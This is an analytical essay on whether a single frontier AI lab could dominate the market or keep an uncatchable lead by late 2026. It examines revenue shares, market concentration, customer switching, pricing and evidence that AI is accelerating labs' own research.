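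Researchers who change labs take unpublished know-how with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. After Llama 4, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI lab. Meta also hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on very large pay packages, and it released Muse Spark less than a year later. This doesn't prove that the new staff were responsible, but it is hard to believe that they used nothing they had learned at their old labs. Know-how also moves this way when labs fail, as Inflection's did to Microsoft and Adept's to Amazon.

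Distillation is faster still. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and released them within days of R1. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. But a lab can distill only models it can query, and a model trained on another model's answers will seldom end up better than the original. Distillation can explain why open-weight models stay a few months behind, but it can't easily explain how a lab takes the lead.

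Renting compute lets a lab compete without first building data centres. By November 2026, xAI's owner, SpaceX, had fallen behind Anthropic, which was renting compute from it. But a rival can stop renting out its chips, and if one company came to own most of the world's supply, other labs could lose this option.

The fifth channel is the falling cost of reaching any given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index and used it to estimate that, because algorithms improve, a lab needs only about a sixth of the compute to match a model from a year earlier. After seven months, it needs about a third (6^(7/12) ≈ 2.8). If the leader's final training run costs $200 million, a follower seven months behind can get the same result for about $70 million, or somewhat less because chips also become cheaper.

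This helps followers survive more than it helps them catch up, because the leader also has the better algorithms and can spend its $200 million on an even better model. If two labs use equally good algorithms and one always has a third of the other's compute, the smaller lab will stay a fixed amount of time behind. On these figures the lag is seven months, assuming compute and algorithms can substitute for each other. The smaller lab will neither drop out nor overtake the larger one. The best open-weight models are close to this position.

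### The case for the prediction

A defender of the deck can argue that the first of the "subsequent cycles" has barely begun, so xAI's rise in 2025 and Meta's return in 2026 don't count against the prediction. And if "companies" means a small group, the obvious members are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This version of the prediction would fail only if an outsider joined them in the next few years.

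That defence works for claim (b). It doesn't rescue claim (c), because at the end of 2026 there is no single leader to catch.

However, public scores may understate what Anthropic has. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reported that Anthropic sold Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but kept its twin, Mythos 5.2, for vetted groups. Anthropic had described the earlier Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5, and even Fable 5 was difficult to test, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5's safeguards handed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026), Linford reported that an outside research team had used an unreleased Anthropic model in early November to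 prove an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing. He also reported that evaluators judged Anthropic's pace to have doubled. If that pace lasted and rivals didn't match it, Anthropic would pull away from them, as the prediction requires.

Hidden models make catching up harder as well as measurement, since rivals can't distil a model they can't query. But other labs besides Anthropic also hold models back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners two weeks before the public. The unreleased Anthropic model may also have been an early version of Fable 5.2, which came out days after the proof. A hidden model would need to score just over 200, about 28 points more than its rivals' public models, to be one two-year training cycle ahead of them. Nobody outside the labs can rule that out, but OpenAI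 took only eight days to match the last lead that outsiders could see.

The other possibility is that public tests make unequal models look equal. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty level should score 98.5%, and one 25 points above should score 99.5%. That five-point gap represents a four-month lead, but it changes the score by only one percentage point, which a few badly written questions could hide. Several well-known tests have reached this stage. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Epoch AI's index can still separate the top models, but only because some harder tests remain.

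Some direct evidence of compression comes from Hong, who gave the leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the index. A month earlier, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had been about equal on this kind of work. Anthropic may have moved ahead in between, but the tasks are few and all come from one research group.

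GDPx, a harder benchmark with a wider range, gives the opposite order. SemiAnalysis, the industry newsletter, built it from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and the best model scored just 12% when Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced the benchmark in *GDPx*. On 26 November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Scores near zero have the same weakness as scores near 100%. A score of 12% is only about 25 tasks, so luck on four or five of them could change the order.

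## Did customers and revenue go to one firm?

No company has come close to making nearly all sales of frontier AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion. That gave Anthropic about 63% of their combined revenue, and a smaller share of the whole market, which includes Google and others. A year earlier, OpenAI's revenue was about two and a half times Anthropic's. The leader also varies by type of customer, since OpenAI has the most popular consumer product, while Anthropic sells far more to businesses.

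### Consumers

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, which may include people who use only OpenAI's other products. ChatGPT alone had more than a billion in August, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. ChatGPT's closest competitor is Google's Gemini app. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October 2026 that Gemini had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

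ChatGPT's weekly figures and Gemini's monthly figures are not comparable. Suppose 500 million people used Gemini every day and another 500 million asked it one question a month. Google would report 1 billion monthly users, but only about 620 million people would use it in a typical week. A product's monthly count can't be lower than its weekly count, so ChatGPT's lead is probably larger than it looks.

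Comparing each count with its own past is safer. Over roughly the same year, OpenAI's count grew by a little under 50% and Gemini's by a little over 50%. ChatGPT has kept its early lead among consumers for four years, but it isn't pulling away from Gemini. Many people presumably use both apps, so one can gain a user without the other losing one.

The number of users is also a poor guide to revenue. Business customers' share of OpenAI's revenue passed 50% in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). That leaves less than $5 billion from consumers, or about $4 for each weekly user. Anthropic has far fewer users, but they pay much more on average. Sacra counts about 40 million Anthropic customers who each spend less than $100,000 a year, including small companies and independent programmers. They paid an average of about $230 each in the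 twelve months to September.

PitchBook (2026), a data company that covers private firms, put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June. If that still held in the third quarter, the remaining 20% was about $3.4 billion. OpenAI probably still earns more from consumers than Anthropic does, but that lead is much smaller than its lead in users. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions. If the advertisements work, having the most users will be worth more, because advertisers pay to reach people who would never buy a subscription.

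### Businesses

Anthropic started far behind, but its run-rate revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which relies on the company's own statements. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* puts run-rate revenue at more than $9 billion by January 2026.

Actual revenue was much lower than run rate. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, about half its run rate at the end of the year. OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, also half the run rate it forecasts for December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*. Even insiders' figures can be badly wrong. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited people familiar with OpenAI's finances who put its run rate at almost $70 billion. Nine days later, she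 reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that it was $50 billion.

Quarterly revenue is a better measure. Anthropic first published detailed accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and added the third quarter a week later (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from people who know what it told investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collected them from several newspapers. OpenAI's first two figures in the table are calculated from the growth rates in those reports.

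| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.4 billion | 29% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | 45% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 63% |

OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue fell from 71% to 37% in a year, while its own revenue almost tripled. Nadella described this kind of situation when he defended Microsoft's smaller share of the coding assistant market.

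Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to data from the corporate card company Ramp, cited in Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The data cover only companies that use Ramp's cards, and customer counts don't measure spending. But the date fits the quarterly figures, in which Anthropic took the lead between April and June.

Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. Had the trend from the first half of the year continued, Anthropic would have left OpenAI far behind by the autumn. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out that the third quarter was the first in which Anthropic added fewer dollars than in the quarter before ($5.4 billion, after $6.8 billion).

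Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with others in practical quality. He thinks people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Fable had problems over how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer, and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Astra can explain only a little of the slowdown, because it came out less than four weeks before the quarter ended.

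Price cuts also explain only a little of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth. Together with contractual discounts, they reduced its revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%.

The two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue and treats Amazon's cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through partners such as Microsoft. 董 reports that investors tried to convert the figures to a common basis but didn't have enough information. But the accounting difference would have to be very large to put OpenAI ahead. If OpenAI's revenue stayed the same, Anthropic's would have to be 41% lower to match it, although counting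 all its partners' sales would raise OpenAI's revenue.

Google sells Gemini through its cloud and office software and uses it in products that earn money from advertising, so its AI revenue cannot be clearly separated from its other revenue. No figure for Google is comparable with those for the other two firms.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. If four firms have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is

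40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, and they are more suspicious of mergers there. This market's score of 3,000 is far above that line, but nobody has won it, because the largest firm has less than half and three others have the rest. The score is what about 3.3 equal firms would produce (10,000 divided by 3,000). If one firm had 90% of sales, the standard for claim (a), the index would be at least 8,100.

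Suppose the frontier AI market is everything labs earned worldwide between July and September 2026 from their models and from products built on them. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have usable totals. Counting just those two, the shares are 63% and 37%, and the index is about 5,330. This is close to meaningless, because any market with two sellers scores at least 5,000. Adding other sellers lowers the index quickly. The other labs' revenue in this table is invented.

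| Revenue of other labs | Anthropic's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 5,330 |
| $10 billion (Google $5 billion, five labs with $1 billion each) | 46% | 3,060 |
| $20 billion (Google $10 billion, ten labs with $1 billion each) | 36% | 2,260 |

Leaving out competitors can only overstate Anthropic's share, so its true share is at most 63%, well short of 90%. The market is highly concentrated unless the other labs together earned more than $19 billion in the quarter, more than Anthropic did. Even then, the index would fall below 1,800 only if that money was spread thinly over many sellers.

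A narrower market gives a higher share. If only sales to businesses count, Anthropic had about $13.6 billion on PitchBook's percentage and OpenAI a little over $5 billion on Blake's, so Anthropic's share is at most 73%. Both percentages are rough. This is the closest any firm comes to winning a market here, but it still leaves out Google, and OpenAI's sales to businesses were growing quickly. (In *Scoop*, Mills reported that they had more than doubled since July, though this came from the same sources as the wrong total.)

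The HHI also doesn't show which firm leads. In the third quarter of 2025, when OpenAI had 71% of the two companies' revenue, the two-firm index was about 5,890. It was not much lower a year later, when Anthropic was ahead. The index can be the same for a market where the leader changes within a year and one where the same firm stays on top, even though the first is much more competitive.

Amodei's comparison with cloud computing looks a little optimistic on this measure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 29%, 20% and 13% of the cloud market in 2025, which contributes 1,410 to the index. The many smaller providers add little, so the total is probably around 1,500. Frontier AI seems considerably more concentrated than cloud computing. Amodei's "three, maybe four" firms would score 3,333 or 2,500 if they were equal in size and had no other competitors, which is close to the table's two scenarios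 that include other labs.

### Valuations

In May 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. That was above OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to iAfrica. Both figures are now out of date. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI was completing a new round at $1.25 trillion and had delayed its stock market listing until 2027.

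Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering ever. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) values the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at that price, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) values it at about $1.3 trillion. Both give the same share price, so they presumably counted different sets of shares.

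Investors value two competitors at more than $1 trillion each, which shows that they don't think the contest is over, but not whether they expect a single winner. Investors who were certain of a single winner but unsure which company it would be might pay the same prices. If the winner will be worth $3 trillion and the loser nothing, and each company has an even chance of winning, each is worth $1.5 trillion today.

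### How easily customers switch

A leader can keep its customers without having the best product if switching is difficult. Economists call this lock-in. To change AI suppliers, a company might have to rewrite instructions tuned to one model, test everything again and get the new supplier approved by its security team.

Anthropic's customers have mostly stayed. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who left. PitchBook had estimated 140% in June, with an upper limit of 170%. But high retention doesn't show that customers are locked in, because spending on AI rose almost everywhere, and a company that spends nine times as much on Claude may also spend nine times as much on GPT.

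Anthropic's customers have committed far less money to it than it has committed to its suppliers. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage, which customers pay for by the token, and 21% from subscriptions. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had not yet recorded, less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, including almost $70 billion within twelve months.

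Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them when a new release changes which model is best for a task. This makes it easy for a lab to win back lost business, which may partly explain why OpenAI recovered so quickly in the third quarter. It also means that a lab with a better model can't count on keeping the extra sales once its model falls behind.

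Some large customers also have reason to spread their spending because the labs they buy from compete with them. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude for Legal. Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code, built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot, a Chinese lab. A lab that wants to grow by selling finished products will keep entering its customers' markets, giving some of them a reason to leave each time. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, so it could lose a lot of revenue if a few of them moved their spending elsewhere.

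Lock-in could still grow. Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly sell agents that remember earlier work, follow a company's saved instructions and connect to its files and software. Replacing such an agent is harder than sending the same question to a different model. A company that switched could keep some of those connections, because Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking software and data to AI systems, also works with other labs' models. It probably couldn't transfer the memory an agent had built up over a year.

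### Falling prices

Both leading labs have been cutting their prices, which a company with no serious rivals would have little reason to do. The Straits Times lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery. In one week of August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, and Claude Opus 5 was ninth. OpenRouter ranks models by tokens used, though, which favours cheap models over those that earn the most.

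The price of a given level of capability has fallen even within Anthropic's range. Claude Fable 5.1, which briefly had the top benchmark score in September, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. By October customers could buy Claude Opus 5.5, which scored five points higher on the same index, for $4 and $20. That is a 60% lower price per token within about two months. The saving on a whole task may be smaller or larger, because models differ in how many tokens they need.

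Price cuts like these make it hard to turn a lead into a monopoly, but they may not last. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, while Anthropic had an adjusted profit margin of 15%. (Adjusted figures leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares. With all costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million.) OpenAI's investors are partly subsidizing its customers. If they stopped covering its losses, OpenAI would have to raise prices or spend less on new models, and Anthropic could gain market share without having improved.

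### Who owns the route to the customer

Google has advantages that no other lab can buy. It can put Gemini into its search engine, the Chrome browser, Android phones and its office software, and it trains and runs its models on chips it designed. Distribution seems to have made Google a serious competitor, but it has not yet been enough for Gemini to overtake ChatGPT. Gemini gained 350 million monthly users in a year, and OpenAI's total rose by a similar number over the same period. People evidently still go out of their way to open ChatGPT.

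It has mattered even less in the business market, partly because the companies that own the main route to customers sell almost everyone's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their clouds, so a company can buy it through an account it already has. This lets a lab with no cloud of its own reach the same customers as Google. The cloud providers also benefit, because they keep part of each sale.

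Claude competes directly with Gemini on Google's cloud, but Google also owns part of Anthropic and is one of its largest suppliers, with commitments from Anthropic worth at least $121 billion. If Claude took every business customer from Gemini, Google would lose sales of its own model, but it would still rent computers to Anthropic and own part of the company.

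## Would AI that builds better AI make a lead permanent?

AI that does research can make a lead permanent only if it speeds up the leader more than the labs behind it. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and weaker evidence of the same at OpenAI, but little sign that either lab was pulling ahead of the other.

The self-improvement argument depends less on customers than the other arguments for claim (c), an uncatchable lead in capability. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea of self-improving AI to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. But a lab's AI could surpass human intelligence without the lab getting any further ahead of other labs.

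### Amodei's argument about countries

Dario Amodei made a version of the argument in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defended American limits on selling AI chips to China. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that it would need millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, he argued, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help make smarter AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

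This resembles the 2023 deck's "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", but Amodei was writing about countries and said only that it was possible. He also wrote that several American companies would definitely have enough chips. In his scenario, then, the leading bloc has several leading labs, and he gave no reason to think one of them would leave the others behind.

His reasoning about countries is hard to apply to companies. He expected ideas to spread, since every frontier lab regularly finds ways to get the same result with less compute. He thought American and Chinese labs would soon adopt any of DeepSeek's methods they did not already have. He thought China might lack chips, mainly because American law kept them out. No such law stops Google or OpenAI from buying chips, so Anthropic's lead over them would have to last without that barrier.

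404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that Amodei was offering only a choice between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one. Amodei did consider a world in which both countries have powerful AI, but he doubted that it would stay balanced, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses.

One passage of the essay does apply to companies. Amodei thought several of them could make good reasoning models only because this kind of training was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. He was partly right. DeepSeek fell from one month behind the leader to nine months behind by April 2026, but the top three labs kept overtaking one another.

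### What Anthropic told the public and its investors

Anthropic set out its own case in June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. They wrote that recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable, and described three possible futures:

- Progress stalls, because AI never learns the judgement of a great researcher or because chips and electricity run short.
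- AI does most of the work of development while people choose the directions and judge the results.
- AI builds its own successors, and the pace depends on how much compute it has and how quickly it finds more efficient methods.

Favaro and Clark thought the evidence pointed to the second future, but they did not predict which labs would survive in any of the futures. They mentioned competitors in a passage about pausing development, where they treated leads as easy to lose. They wrote that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is", and that a lab that secretly carried on while others paused could inherit the lead.

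Four months later, Anthropic had to describe its research to prospective shareholders in its S-1. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement. He also read Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Press accounts that quote the filing support the first part of Mowshowitz's reading better than the second. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research". Anthropic was warning that misaligned models could undermine that work, and the quoted passage contains nothing about rivals. Nolan also notes that Anthropic gave the usual warnings about competition, so Mowshowitz may have been summarising one of those.

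Even if he is right, Anthropic was not repeating the deck's prediction. A company that must automate its research to avoid losing presumably expects its rivals to automate theirs. If they all succeed, each may need automation to keep up, but automation may not be enough for any of them to win.

Anthropic also told investors how close it was to a threshold in its safety policy. A lab meets the threshold if it makes two years' worth of progress in one, measured against its pace without much help from AI, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing:

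| Filed | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened to it in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

The last of these rests on a forecast. Anthropic wrote that it made the determination "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In a document dated the day before, it wrote that it didn't think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. It hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

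The threshold also measures Anthropic only against its own past pace. A lab could meet the threshold by doubling its pace and still fall behind a rival that had tripled its own.

### A simple model of a lead

A small equation shows what a permanent lead would require. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. Let *L* be the leader's lead in months. Each month, the lead changes by

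*b* + (*a* − *s*)*L*.

Here *b* is the part of the leader's advantage that doesn't depend on the size of its lead, for example from having more chips. The number *a* measures how much a lead speeds up the lab that has it, and *s* measures how fast followers copy. If *b* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.05, then each month the fixed advantage adds a fifth of a month to the lead, while copying removes 5% of the lead.

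If *a* is smaller than *s*, the lead settles at *L* = *b* / (*s* − *a*), where gains and losses are equal. If *a* is larger, each month of lead adds more to the lead than copying removes, so the lead grows without limit. The table starts from a lead of four months, about the widest any lab has had on public scores since January 2025.

| *a* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | In the long run |
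|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | stays at 4 months |
| 0.03 | 5.3 months | 6.3 months | 8.2 months | settles at 10 months |
| 0.06 | 7.1 months | 10.5 months | 23.7 months | grows without limit |

A lab can therefore benefit a good deal from its own AI and still have a limited lead. With *a* at 0.03, being ten months ahead gives a lab an extra 0.3 months of progress every month, but copying cancels all of that gain.

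The cases are also hard to tell apart early on. After a year, the lead that will grow forever is less than two months longer than the one that will stop growing at ten months. Benchmark scores are too imprecise to show a difference of that size reliably, and the date of a release can easily shift a lead by a month or two. Someone who believes the runaway case has begun could therefore be right, even with little evidence so far.

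The equation treats *a* and *s* as fixed, but they probably change. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, *a* should fall over time. If the leader stops releasing its best models or publishing its methods, *s* should fall too.

### When everyone speeds up

Faster progress does not necessarily lengthen a lead. Suppose a lab's pace depends only on how good its current model is, and the follower is four months behind. In four months the follower will have a model as good as the leader's is today, and it will then improve as fast as the leader is improving now. The follower therefore stays four months behind, however much AI speeds up both labs. This is the case *a* = 0 in the equation.

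Even if a follower stays four months behind, the gap in what the models can do grows if both labs speed up. A four-month lag equals 4.7 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index when both labs gain 14 points a year, and 9.3 points when they gain 28. The follower could then have a much worse product than the leader, which might matter a great deal to customers or to an army.

If both labs instead get a new method at the same moment and it doubles their pace, the gap stays at 4.7 points. The follower can now cover that distance in two months, half its previous delay.

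For *a* to be above zero, being ahead must bring the leader something more than AI's help with research, something the follower will not have when it reaches the same level. It might be money from customers who want only the best model, which the leader can spend on more compute for the next one. It might also be data from millions of hours of its own agents' work, or a method that it manages to keep secret.

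### How much faster Anthropic has become

Anthropic has published more than any other lab about the use of AI in its own research. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) cites a figure of 90% from the S-1. The higher figure may not reflect an increase, because Anthropic's leaders had already used 90% for a broader count that included scripts and experimental code.

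In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In a March poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

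Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic's tests of other parts gave more mixed results. In one, Claude gets the code for training a small model and must make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold less than a year later. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is.

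In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

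Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models could often improve on a mistake but seldom on a good decision, and a lab needs good decisions to find something its rivals haven't.

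Later in 2026, Claude was leading a quarter of the work on Anthropic's next models, according to the press report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how labs oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. It also gives a snapshot from inside Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google reported the same things, outsiders could compare the labs, as estimating *a* would require.

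The best evidence on Anthropic's overall pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the eleven weeks METR's staff spent at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

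That would be a large effect, but the estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explains the lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well it applies to messier work.

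In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also checked Anthropic's August report and judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the policy threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that they had not. Zinner explains that Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version.

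### Did OpenAI speed up as well?

METR's estimate describes Anthropic's own pace, but a lead depends on its pace relative to other labs. Public scores allow a rough comparison. In August 2025 Anthropic was almost six points behind OpenAI, its main rival, on Epoch AI's index, and in mid-November 2026 the two were level. Anthropic had gained about five months on OpenAI over fifteen months. If both labs had started at the same pace and only Anthropic had sped up to 1.9 times that pace, it would have gained about eleven months in the first year alone (0.9 × 12 ≈ 11).

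One explanation is that OpenAI was already moving at the higher speed. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues this in a response to METR's findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On this account, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it dominated the frontier for a while. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, and it caught up. Each lab sped up once, at different times, and the frontier as a whole never sped up fourfold.

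nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is simply the benefit of large-scale training for reasoning, arriving about a year late. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. If that is right, METR has attributed too much of the change to AI, and the episode is an example of a follower adopting the leader's method. METR had access to internal data that nostalgebraist didn't, but it was itself unsure of the 80% figure and thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

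OpenAI may be speeding up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the pretraining loss that OpenAI had published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on passages of the company's own code. A lower loss means better predictions. On the paper's scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

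In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that this sudden change came from OpenAI releasing a backlog of human ideas while also putting unused compute to work. A believer in runaway progress might instead credit AI-driven research. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, gw writes, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks other explanations have to beat this one.

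It is also unclear how much the lower loss matters in practice. OpenAI's models still follow the trend on two broader indexes of capability. In a research note of 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this is correct, a lab can make big gains in the first stage of training without equally big gains in what its finished models can do.

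OpenAI's improvement makes a runaway lead for Anthropic less likely, whatever caused it. If AI caused it, both labs have a working loop in which AI helps build better AI. If human ideas and spare compute caused it, a rival can still make very large gains without such a loop.

### What still takes time

An eightfold increase in code and a twofold increase in progress are compatible, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

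1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. Imagine that writing and testing code takes 60% of the time in a research project, and that AI makes it eight times faster. The project then goes only 2.1 times faster (1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.075)). Even if the code took no time at all, the project would go no more than 2.5 times faster.

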